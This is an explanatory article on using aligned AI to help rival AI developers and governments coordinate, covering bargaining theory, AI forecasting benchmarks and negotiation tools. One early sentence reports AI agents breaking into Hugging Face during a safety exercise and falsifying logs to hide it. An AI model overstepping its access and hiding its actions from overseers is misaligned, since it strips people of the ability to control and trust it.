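# Aligned AI as a tool for solving the coordination problems that advanced AI creates

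## The proposal, and why rivals fail to agree

Using aligned AI for coordination is a proposal in AI safety and AI governance. Its supporters argue that AI systems that reliably do what their operators want could help rival companies and states reach and keep agreements, and so reduce a danger that advanced AI creates. The proposed systems would forecast, negotiate, inspect, enforce and defend.

An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good. An intent-aligned system that works for a fraudster tries to commit fraud. Much of AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which doesn't cover political risk, the danger that comes from the choices and conflicts of people, companies and states rather than from an AI system disobeying them.

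A race between AI developers is a political risk with the structure of a coordination problem, in which each party, acting on its own incentives, helps bring about an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have agreed on. Suppose that two developers would both rather spend another year on safety tests. Each expects to lose its customers, or its country's military lead, if it waits alone, so neither waits. Intent alignment doesn't change these incentives, because an obedient system will help its operator go faster if that is what the operator wants. Some people in government see the stakes this way. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported a warning from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

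The proposal therefore assumes a world in which developers have achieved intent alignment but the race continues. Developers have not yet achieved it. In 2026, according to the US broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The assumption is still useful because it shows how much danger would remain even if developers solved the technical problem.

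### The tools

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the proposal in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think rapid AI progress is today's greatest source of existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but that it could also equip people to meet them. They sort the useful applications into three groups, for noticing a threat, agreeing on a response and carrying it out.

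Epistemic applications help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen. The main example is forecasting, especially of new technologies and their strategic consequences. If two rival governments both trusted a forecasting system with a strong record, their expectations would move closer together. Epistemic applications also include AI fact-checkers and, more speculatively, systems that help people with moral philosophy and so guard against large ethical mistakes.

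Coordination-enabling applications help groups with different interests act together. Negotiation tools could explore the options when talks have too many parties or too little time for human negotiators to do so, and could process each side's confidential information without passing it on. Verification tools could monitor compliance with a treaty or inspect arms without leaking what they observe, and sufficiently robust systems might enforce some treaty provisions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add tools for structured transparency, which means monitoring that answers a narrow question, such as whether anyone at a site is building a weapon, while keeping everything else private.

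Risk-targeted applications deal with particular dangers. One is the automation of AI safety research, whose main aim has already been met if we assume intent alignment. The others are still useful. Screening systems could stop someone from ordering the materials for a new pandemic virus, and biosurveillance could catch an outbreak early. Better information security would make it harder to steal powerful AI models. It could also help developers agree to slow down, because a developer who does so has less to fear if nobody can overtake it by theft.

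Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue about what people should build, and for building it early enough to matter, but they did not test any of these tools. They also warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and hold it against the rest of society. Commitment tools, they add, could set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or could let humanity permanently fix certain choices before it is wise enough to make them.

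The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took up the proposal in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It draws heavily on the Forethought paper, so its agreement adds little independent support. It is also more cautious, describing the area as immature and the most useful work in it as uncertain. Much of the case rests on the assumption that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from failure to find a better solution, and that relatively few come from people who want to do harm. 80,000 Hours states this assumption openly and presents it as a guess.

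Forethought extended the paper in 2026 with a series of articles, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*. The paper lists types of tool, while 80,000 Hours recommends the sketches for finding particular projects that someone could start.

### A live case

The United States and China now have a small agreement of the kind that such tools would need to expand. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American text with the Chinese State Council's. The two are almost the same, except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither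 commits either government to slow down. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the text that the Treasury released, he said his aim for the wider relationship was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

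Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He said this was separate from the competition for AI supremacy, in which American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks contained the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides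 would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In early December, the two leaders were days away from a fourth meeting, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

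So the two leaders meet unusually often, have agreed to talk, and say they see a shared danger. Why is it so hard to get further?

### Why fighting is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard framework for such questions in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational leaders fail to find a peaceful settlement. War destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting would.

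For example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 20 whatever the result.

- Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A.
- Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B.

A does better by settling than by fighting if it gets more than 40, and B does if it keeps more than 20, which leaves less than 80 for A. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 80 to a fight. These splits are the bargaining range.

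The range is 40 wide, which is the sum of what the two sides would lose by fighting. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from 100*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to 100*p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Changing *p* moves the range up or down but does not close it. A weaker party gets a worse deal, but weakness alone does not give it a reason to fight.

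The same arithmetic applies to an AI race if "fighting" means racing without restraint, the costs are the expense and the risk of disaster, and the split is a deal on pace, access or shared profits. For simplicity, it assumes that both parties care about expected value, that neither enjoys the fight, and that the prize is divisible.

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) builds on Fearon to classify the ways such bargains fail. It is about conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level abilities or better), but many of its examples involve countries, and the reasoning applies to any party that maximises expected utility. The main causes of failure are private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, and a party not finding conflict costly in the first place. Clifton considers his full list exhaustive apart from some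 implausible edge cases, and gives an informal argument for this.

### Private information

Suppose the prize is still 100 and the costs are still 20, but the two sides disagree about who would win. A thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 0.4.

A now values fighting at 90 − 20 = 70, so it demands at least 70. B values fighting at 60 − 20 = 40, so it concedes at most 60. No deal satisfies both, so there is no bargaining range. In this example, the range disappears whenever the two estimates differ by more than 0.4, which is the combined cost of fighting divided by the value of the prize.

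That ratio matters for AI because parties who think the winner of the race takes nearly everything can fail to reach a deal over a small disagreement about who is ahead. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the costs stay the same, a disagreement of just 0.04 is enough to rule out a deal. If the parties also come to believe that the race might end in catastrophe, the costs rise too, and the range of possible deals widens again. A trusted forecast could help by bringing their estimates of the race's outcome closer together and by giving them the same picture of its dangers.

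American and Chinese estimates may well differ. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). The Straits Times quoted Bessent as saying that Chinese chip production is "probably many years behind". These remarks are about slightly different things, and neither is a measurement, but they suggest the kind of gap in the example.

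The parties don't simply share what they know, because each has a reason to misstate its position. In the original example, A will settle for 40. If B could persuade A that A's chance was 0.4 instead of 0.6, A would settle for 20. A weak B gains by sounding strong, and A knows this, so A discounts what B says even when B is strong. The same problem applies to aims. The Korea Times reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China". He may well mean it, but a government that did want to strangle China would have every reason to say the same, so Beijing can learn little from the statement alone.

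War can follow from this even when nobody has misjudged anything. Suppose that A does not know whether B is weak (A would win with probability 0.6) or strong (A would win with probability 0.3). A weak B will concede up to 80. A strong B values fighting at 70 − 20 = 50 and will concede at most 50. If A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it has two sensible options:

- Demand 50, which either sort of B accepts. A gets 50 for certain.
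- Demand 80. A weak B accepts. A strong B fights, and A gets 30 − 20 = 10.

Let *q* be the probability that B is weak. The larger demand is better for A when 80*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 50, which is true when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.7, it makes the larger demand and accepts a 30% chance of war. Clifton is referring to this trade-off between risk and reward when he says a country may rationally fight because its opponent will probably give in quickly.

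Proof seems to be the remedy, and in some settings the possibility of proof is enough. A strong B shows its evidence because doing so gets it a better deal. Once the strongest have shown theirs, silence suggests weakness, so those of middling strength do better to show theirs too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the weakest staying silent, so everyone can tell who they are.

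Rivals do not always disclose their private information. Clifton gives the example of a country whose strength depends partly on a secret military technology. If the country can prove its strength only by showing the technology, the rival may learn how to counter it, and the country would lose that advantage. Sometimes no proof is feasible, because a party's willingness to fight depends on too many things for anyone to summarise or check. The country with the secret needs conditional disclosure, in which it reveals its information only if the rival commits to a particular agreement and to not misusing what it learns. Clifton cites a result from his work with Anthony DiGiovanni that parties able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient outcome available to them. He imagines AGIs making copies of themselves that inspect one another and send back only the facts needed for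 the bargain.

For companies and states, the nearest equivalent is an AI inspector, a system that examines one party's confidential records and reports only agreed conclusions to another. The US-China incident channel is a much cruder way to address the same problem, and even that needs considerable preparation. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

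### Promises that nobody can rely on

Now suppose both sides have perfect information. They agree that A would win today with probability 0.6, and that A's chance will soon fall to 0.1 as B grows stronger. B offers A 50 when they later divide the prize, if A keeps the peace until then.

If A fights today, it can expect 40. If it waits, B will be able to expect 90 − 20 = 70 from a fight, so B will concede at most 30. B will then have no reason to hand over 50, and A will have no way to make it do so. Both sides can see this in advance, so A prefers to fight now for an expected 40 rather than wait for at most 30.

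B loses by this too, since it gets 20 from a fight today and would have kept 50 under its own offer. B would gladly bind itself to that offer if it could. This is a commitment problem, a failure to agree because a party cannot make others believe that it will keep its word later. Whether A fights depends on the size of the shift. In this example, waiting becomes a losing choice for A once its future chance drops below 0.2, because even B's largest later concession is then less than the 40 that A can get today. This is worrying for AI, where people on all sides expect large and rapid changes in relative power. Clifton names two ways out for the rising country, both of which are promises about the future. It could commit to not becoming much more powerful, or to compensating the other country for its weaker position.

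A prize that the parties cannot divide also creates a commitment problem. Clifton's example is a holy site, and being first to a decisive technology might be another. A and B could hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than the 40 and 20 they expect from fighting. After the draw, the loser has nothing and expects to do better by fighting. The lottery therefore prevents fighting only if the loser has committed beforehand to accept the result.

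The race between developers is the simplest case. Suppose two developers each get 60 if both slow down and 30 if both race, while one that races alone gets 80 and leaves the other with 10. Each does better by racing, whether the other slows down (80 instead of 60) or races (30 instead of 10), so both race and get only 30. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both would sign a binding contract to slow down if anyone could offer them one.

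Monitoring can partly substitute for such a contract. Suppose B, the rising power in the earlier example, promises to stop its build-up. If A can detect cheating early, when A's chance of winning has fallen only to 0.55, a fight is still worth 35 to A, and B will still concede up to 75. B has gained little by cheating, so A can trust the promise. Detecting the cheating only once A's chance has fallen to 0.1 would not help A. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text, and neither government has described a way to check compliance with it.

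Clifton points out that perfect commitment and disclosure might remove these causes of conflict, but a partial improvement could make conflict worse. A party whose threats have become more credible may make more of them and have to carry some of them out.

### Clashing demands

Now suppose that A and B know all the facts, can make binding promises, and both want a deal between 40 and 80. They still have to agree on which one. A publicly binds itself to accept nothing below 70, and at the same moment B binds itself to give A no more than 50. These commitments are incompatible, so they fight, even though a deal at either 50 or 70 would have been better for both.

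Neither of them was necessarily foolish. If A demands 70 and B gives way, A gets 70. If B also holds firm, they fight and A gets 40. Accepting B's terms would give A 50. A should therefore expect to do better by holding out if it thinks the chance that B will yield is above one in three, and the same calculation gives the same threshold for B. Two cautious bargainers could each believe the other is 40% likely to back down, both hold out, and each end up worse off than if they had accepted the other's terms.

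Miscoordination occurs when the parties insist on different acceptable agreements, or misjudge what the other will insist on. In Clifton's analysis, neither disclosure nor commitment solves this problem, because each party may still have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. Stronger tools for commitment could even make the problem worse by rewarding whoever commits first, a dynamic known as a commitment race. Conditional commitments can help somewhat. The parties can agree in advance that if their demands turn out to be incompatible, they will bargain again before either carries out a threat.

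An AI mediator, which serves all the parties and proposes terms to them, is the natural candidate among the AI tools here. A proposal that both sides trust gives them a single point to settle on. An AI delegate, which negotiates for one party, could easily take part in the extra rounds of bargaining, but a delegate instructed to hold out for 70 would reproduce the problem.

Fearon and Clifton both ask why *rational* parties fight, but their explanations leave out the limits on real negotiators' time and attention. Even skilled negotiators miss deals. In talks with thirty governments and several linked issues, an agreement that everyone would accept may exist without anyone having thought of it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's case for automated negotiation rests largely on these human limits.

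### When a party does not mind the conflict

Everything so far has assumed that fighting is a loss to both sides. Take that away and there may be nothing to agree on.

Suppose that A benefits from the fight itself, because it hates B or because fighting improves its leader's standing at home, and that this turns A's cost of 20 into a net gain of 25. Fighting is now worth 60 + 25 = 85 to A, but B will still concede at most 80. The bargaining range is empty even though both sides know all the facts and could make binding promises. Clifton describes two pure forms of such preferences: spite, where one party wants the other to do badly, and unforgivingness, where a party would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than settle on any terms but its own. He thinks conflict is quite unlikely to cost a party literally nothing.

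Milder forms, such as rivalry, are easier to imagine, and they shrink the bargaining range without emptying it. Suppose A and B each care only about their lead over the other. If they fight, A can expect 40 and B 20, a lead of 20 for A. A split of 60 to 40 gives A the same lead, and every other split leaves one of them in a worse relative position than fighting would. The bargaining range, which was 40 wide, shrinks to a single point at which both are indifferent between peace and war. People who describe AI mainly as a contest for supremacy have preferences somewhat like these. Clifton adds that AI systems could acquire similar preferences in training if developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, since a system can improve its relative score by harming the others.

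The tools that help with agreement take the parties' aims as given. They can find, check or enforce a deal, but they don't help if no deal exists. Better defences can still help the victim, even when they bring the parties no closer to agreement. Suppose B strengthens its defences until A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A, with its net gain of 25 from fighting, now demands at least 45, and B concedes at most 40, so they remain 5 points apart, as before. But B's expected payoff from a fight has risen from 20 to 60, and an A less eager to fight might no longer think the conflict worth starting.

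The value of the whole proposal depends heavily on how common this last case is. 80,000 Hours guesses that few harmful decisions come from people who want harm, which amounts to guessing that most conflicts have a bargaining range that the parties fail to use. The table pairs each cause of failure with the tool that proponents hope will address it.

| Cause of failure | How it appears in the example | Tool meant to address it |
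|---|---|---|
| Private information | A demands at least 70 and B concedes at most 60, because they disagree about who would win | Forecasting systems that both sides trust; AI inspectors and structured transparency |
| Inability to commit | A's chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and B cannot bind itself to pay later | Monitoring of compliance; tools that make promises binding |
| Miscoordination | A insists on 70 and B on 50, though both deals beat fighting | AI mediators; conditional commitments |
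| Too little time or attention | A deal between 40 and 80 exists and nobody finds it | Negotiation tools, including AI delegates |
| Conflict is not costly to a party | A gains 25 from fighting, demands at least 85, and B concedes at most 80 | **No tool.** Defences can limit the damage but do not create a deal |

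## Forecasting what rivals and technologies will do

If two rivals trusted the same AI forecaster, it might bring their expectations close enough together that they could find a deal both would accept. That depends partly on how accurate AI forecasters are, which several organisations now measure. It also depends on whether rivals would believe the forecasts, and accuracy scores can't settle that.

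### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a program that takes it through a series of steps.

Someone must first write a question whose answer will be clear from events. "Will a Chinese company's model rank first on a named leaderboard on 31 December 2027?" is suitable, provided that the writer also specifies how to resolve the question if the leaderboard closes. "Will China catch up with the United States in AI?" is too vague, because two people could watch the same events and still disagree about the answer.

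Next, the system gathers evidence. A leading forecasting system from the company Cassi AI breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and discards outdated or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts from this material, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

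The instructions for a single forecast can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, publishes the prompt for its own bots. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It must also lean towards the status quo because, according to the prompt, "the world changes slowly most of the time".

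Developers can run the system several times, or use several models, and take the median. If five runs give 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the median is 0.6, so the one extreme answer doesn't distort the forecast. They can then correct for over- or underconfidence. If events that the system rated at 0.9 have happened only 80% of the time, they can lower its future forecasts of 0.9 to 0.8. This correction needs a long record of forecasts on similar questions.

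The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents (helpers that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance because too many things would have to go right. Researchers would need to overcome more than 200 viruses, regulators would need to approve the treatments, and people would need to use them for a mild illness. A decision-maker can check and dispute these reasons, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

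The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1 gives an expected 0.20, and hedging at 0.5 gives 0.25. But one score is weak evidence of skill, since even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster reports 0.8, the event doesn't happen one time in five.

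### The record against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest, and on market questions it scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute's test for a difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so equally good forecasters would often show a gap that large by chance. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests didn't find a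 difference, but they don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

The human data in the comparison are also old and limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of the benchmark's data, found that 39 superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved, along with 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone, although superforecasters normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

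Market questions raise a further problem, because ForecastBench supplies a recent market price that forecasters can copy. It reports accuracy on the Brier Index, where constant guesses of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. Dominus calculated that copying the price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the leading systems' research tools, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

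This doesn't refute parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too, but it suggests that much of the accuracy on market questions comes from the market. A negotiator who wants to know about a rival's secret programme will have no market to consult.

To get a new human baseline each season, Metaculus has professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer some of the same new questions as the bots, and it hides their answers from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. The table gives these comparisons since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest one on 1 December. On Metaculus's own scoring rule, zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the Pros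 were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so a small lead for either side would fit the data. The summer gap is even smaller (p = 0.935). Individual Pros kept an edge over individual bots, but it shrank from spring, when nine of the ten beat every bot, to summer, when four did.

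The Metaculus Cup is the best comparison of AI with the public. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions were about events over about four months, such as the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Entrants are not necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches.

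The best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans, and better than most other people, on questions that resolve within a few months. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's AI costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so negotiators could afford to ask hundreds of questions.

### From accuracy to agreement

In the earlier example of clashing estimates, A and B were 0.5 apart on A's chance of winning, and a deal was possible only if the gap was below 0.4. Suppose a forecaster publishes its own estimate, and each side moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. The gap shrinks to 0.5(1 − *w*), so the bargaining range reopens once *w* is above 0.2, even if neither side fully accepts the forecast.

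The forecaster's own number does not appear in that formula, so even a wrong forecast would reopen the range if both sides trusted it. Accuracy matters because it gives both sides good reason to trust the forecast, and because a deal based on a wrong forecast may collapse when they discover the error.

Both sides need to trust the forecaster much more when the stakes are higher. With the larger prize of 1,000, which required a gap below 0.04, each side has to move more than 92% of the way toward the forecaster's estimate. Governments that expect the AI race to decide everything would have to defer to the forecaster almost completely.

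Governments may have good reasons not to accept a shared forecast. A system that reads public sources can correct a government that has misread them, but a government with a secret weapon should discount a forecast that doesn't account for it. Its rival can't easily tell whether that government has secret information or is just overconfident. Shared forecasts therefore help most when both sides have the same evidence but interpret it differently.

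A shared forecast could even start a fight. If A and B both believe that A's chance of winning will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.1, A has a reason to attack before it weakens, even though their estimates agree. This is the commitment problem described earlier. Better forecasts of a shift in power are safe only if the parties can also make promises that last.

A forecast that makes a deal possible may still be unwelcome. If the shared estimate is 0.5, A should accept anything above 30, though it had been demanding at least 70. A leader who has promised the public victory will look for faults in the method. Both sides will also argue over which forecaster to use, since every 0.1 change in the estimate moves the bargaining range by 10.

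In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that people agree to give weight to an AI method before they know its answers, because once the answers are known, people with fixed opinions will have a reason to deny that the method is reliable. For example, two governments could choose several hundred questions that will resolve within a year, publish every system's scores, and agree in advance to consult the most accurate system during later talks. A leader could still reject its answers, but would have to explain why the method was acceptable a year earlier. Forecasting tournaments don't test this argument about incentives, because they measure accuracy and not how leaders respond to bad news.

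Each government would also worry that the other had biased the system. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden proposes that groups with different political loyalties inspect the same system, or train their own and see whether the answers agree. The United States and China both have the expertise to do this, but they may prefer to keep their best forecasting systems to themselves. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, said he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. People talk this way about a competitive advantage, and a government that sees forecasting as one will be slow to share it.

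### Where a good record stops helping

No forecaster has a track record on events that have never happened. A thousand resolved questions about elections and oil prices include no case of an AI project giving one country a decisive military lead. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent average score without having been tested on such events. Sorting the scores by type of question shows this gap, because there are few or no resolved cases of the type that matters.

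AI progress is the nearest thing to a test of such forecasting, and forecasters have done badly on it. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The blog counts among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so the many missed forecasts could amount to one unlucky error. Or forecasters' usual method, which starts from historical rates and adjusts slightly, may be wrong for a field that changes this fast. Metaculus's instruction to favour the status quo follows that method. If the method is at fault, two governments that trusted the best forecasters would both underestimate how quickly the balance between them could change.

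Finnveden proposes having AI systems write forecasting questions and later resolve them automatically, which would produce far more cases for training and testing. This would help most with questions about next week's news, while questions about decisive technologies would remain scarce.

Feedback on long-range forecasts comes too slowly to be useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks such as nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025 it could score 38 near-term questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well on them. That reveals little about who is right about the rest of the century. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new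 for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

Finnveden would use forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts, and then apply the lessons to longer ones. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether analogies tend to mislead, because a long prompt that works for unknown reasons might fail on ten-year forecasts. A bolder proposal is past-casting, in which researchers train a model only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, and ask it to forecast what has happened since. They could then score long-range forecasts immediately.

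Past-casting fails if the answers leak into the model's training data or search results. This can happen when an editor updates an old news article after the event. Finnveden points out that mistaking an old page for a new one does little harm, because the model only loses some evidence, but mistaking a new page for an old one may reveal the answer. He describes how Halawi and colleagues limited their system to a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. If a system does very well on past questions and much worse on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, leakage may be the reason. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust published claims that AI systems beat superforecasters on past questions. Live tournaments avoid leakage, but researchers have to wait for the events to happen.

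Negotiators also need forecasts that are conditional on their own choices, such as whether China would take the lead if American developers paused for six months. If the developers never pause, nobody can score the forecast, so a forecaster can make many of these predictions without building a track record. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts at the institute told the blog's author that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

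Even a correct conditional forecast can be misleading. Developers might be most likely to pause after a serious accident, so a forecast of what follows a pause would include the effects of the accident. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what that decision causes. Success would show that AI can separate causes from coincidences in a game, where the rules are fixed and every move is recorded, but neither is true of governments.

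Some forecasts change the events they are about. Suppose a trusted system puts the chance of a major AI accident this year at 0.8, governments tighten their controls, and no accident happens. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, although it may have prevented a disaster. Now suppose the system tells A that its rival B has a 0.8 chance of breaking their agreement. A breaks it first to protect itself, and B follows. This forecast gets a good score of 0.04, although it helped to destroy the agreement. Keeping a random selection of forecasts sealed until the events are over can help detect this effect. If the sealed forecasts come true at a different rate from similar ones that leaders read, the forecasts are influencing events.

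If everyone relies on one model, everyone inherits its mistakes. Averaging forecasts helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each of *n* forecasts has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is σ²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors reduces the variance to 10% of a single forecast's. If the correlation is 0.8, it falls only to 82%. Two governments could buy forecasts from different companies that use the same underlying model, and mistake the agreement between them for independent confirmation. Shared mistakes show up as errors in the same direction on the same questions, which average scores don't reveal. Some developers already try to reduce the problem. For example, nostreambot, a bot in the Metaculus tournament, includes xAI's Grok partly because its forecasts correlate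 weakly with those of the other models.

Prediction markets may also become a less independent check. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems will soon dominate them. If some AI forecasters follow market prices that other AI forecasters set, a negotiator can mistake a shared error for the judgement of thousands of people. The same problem limits Finnveden's idea of training separate systems and seeing whether they converge, because systems trained on much the same text can converge on the same error. Top human and AI forecasters agreed about the pace of AI progress, and both underestimated it.

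## Helping negotiators find a deal

Two governments that agree about where the AI race is heading still have to find terms both can accept. AI systems could help at every stage, from finding out what each side wants to revising a draft that one side has rejected.

### From priorities to a draft

An AI system first interviews each party privately, asking what it wants and how much it cares about each issue. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that interviews all the parties at the same time and writes a report for the mediator. Its developers compared it with a human mediator in two studies where people prepared to discuss a conflict with a roommate. Climate negotiators from nine African countries did something similar when they met in Bonn in July 2025, using AI to structure their priorities and look for common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's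 *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025).

Priorities matter because parties can gain by conceding one issue in return for another. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, disagree about three issues, and each divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it values getting its way on each.

| Issue | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause in training | 60 | 20 |
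| Scope of inspections | 10 | 50 |
| Share of a joint computing centre | 30 | 30 |

If A and B meet halfway on every issue, each gets 50 points. If instead A gets its way on the pause, B gets its way on inspections, and they split the computing centre equally, A gets 60 + 15 = 75 points and B gets 50 + 15 = 65. Negotiators call trading concessions this way logrolling.

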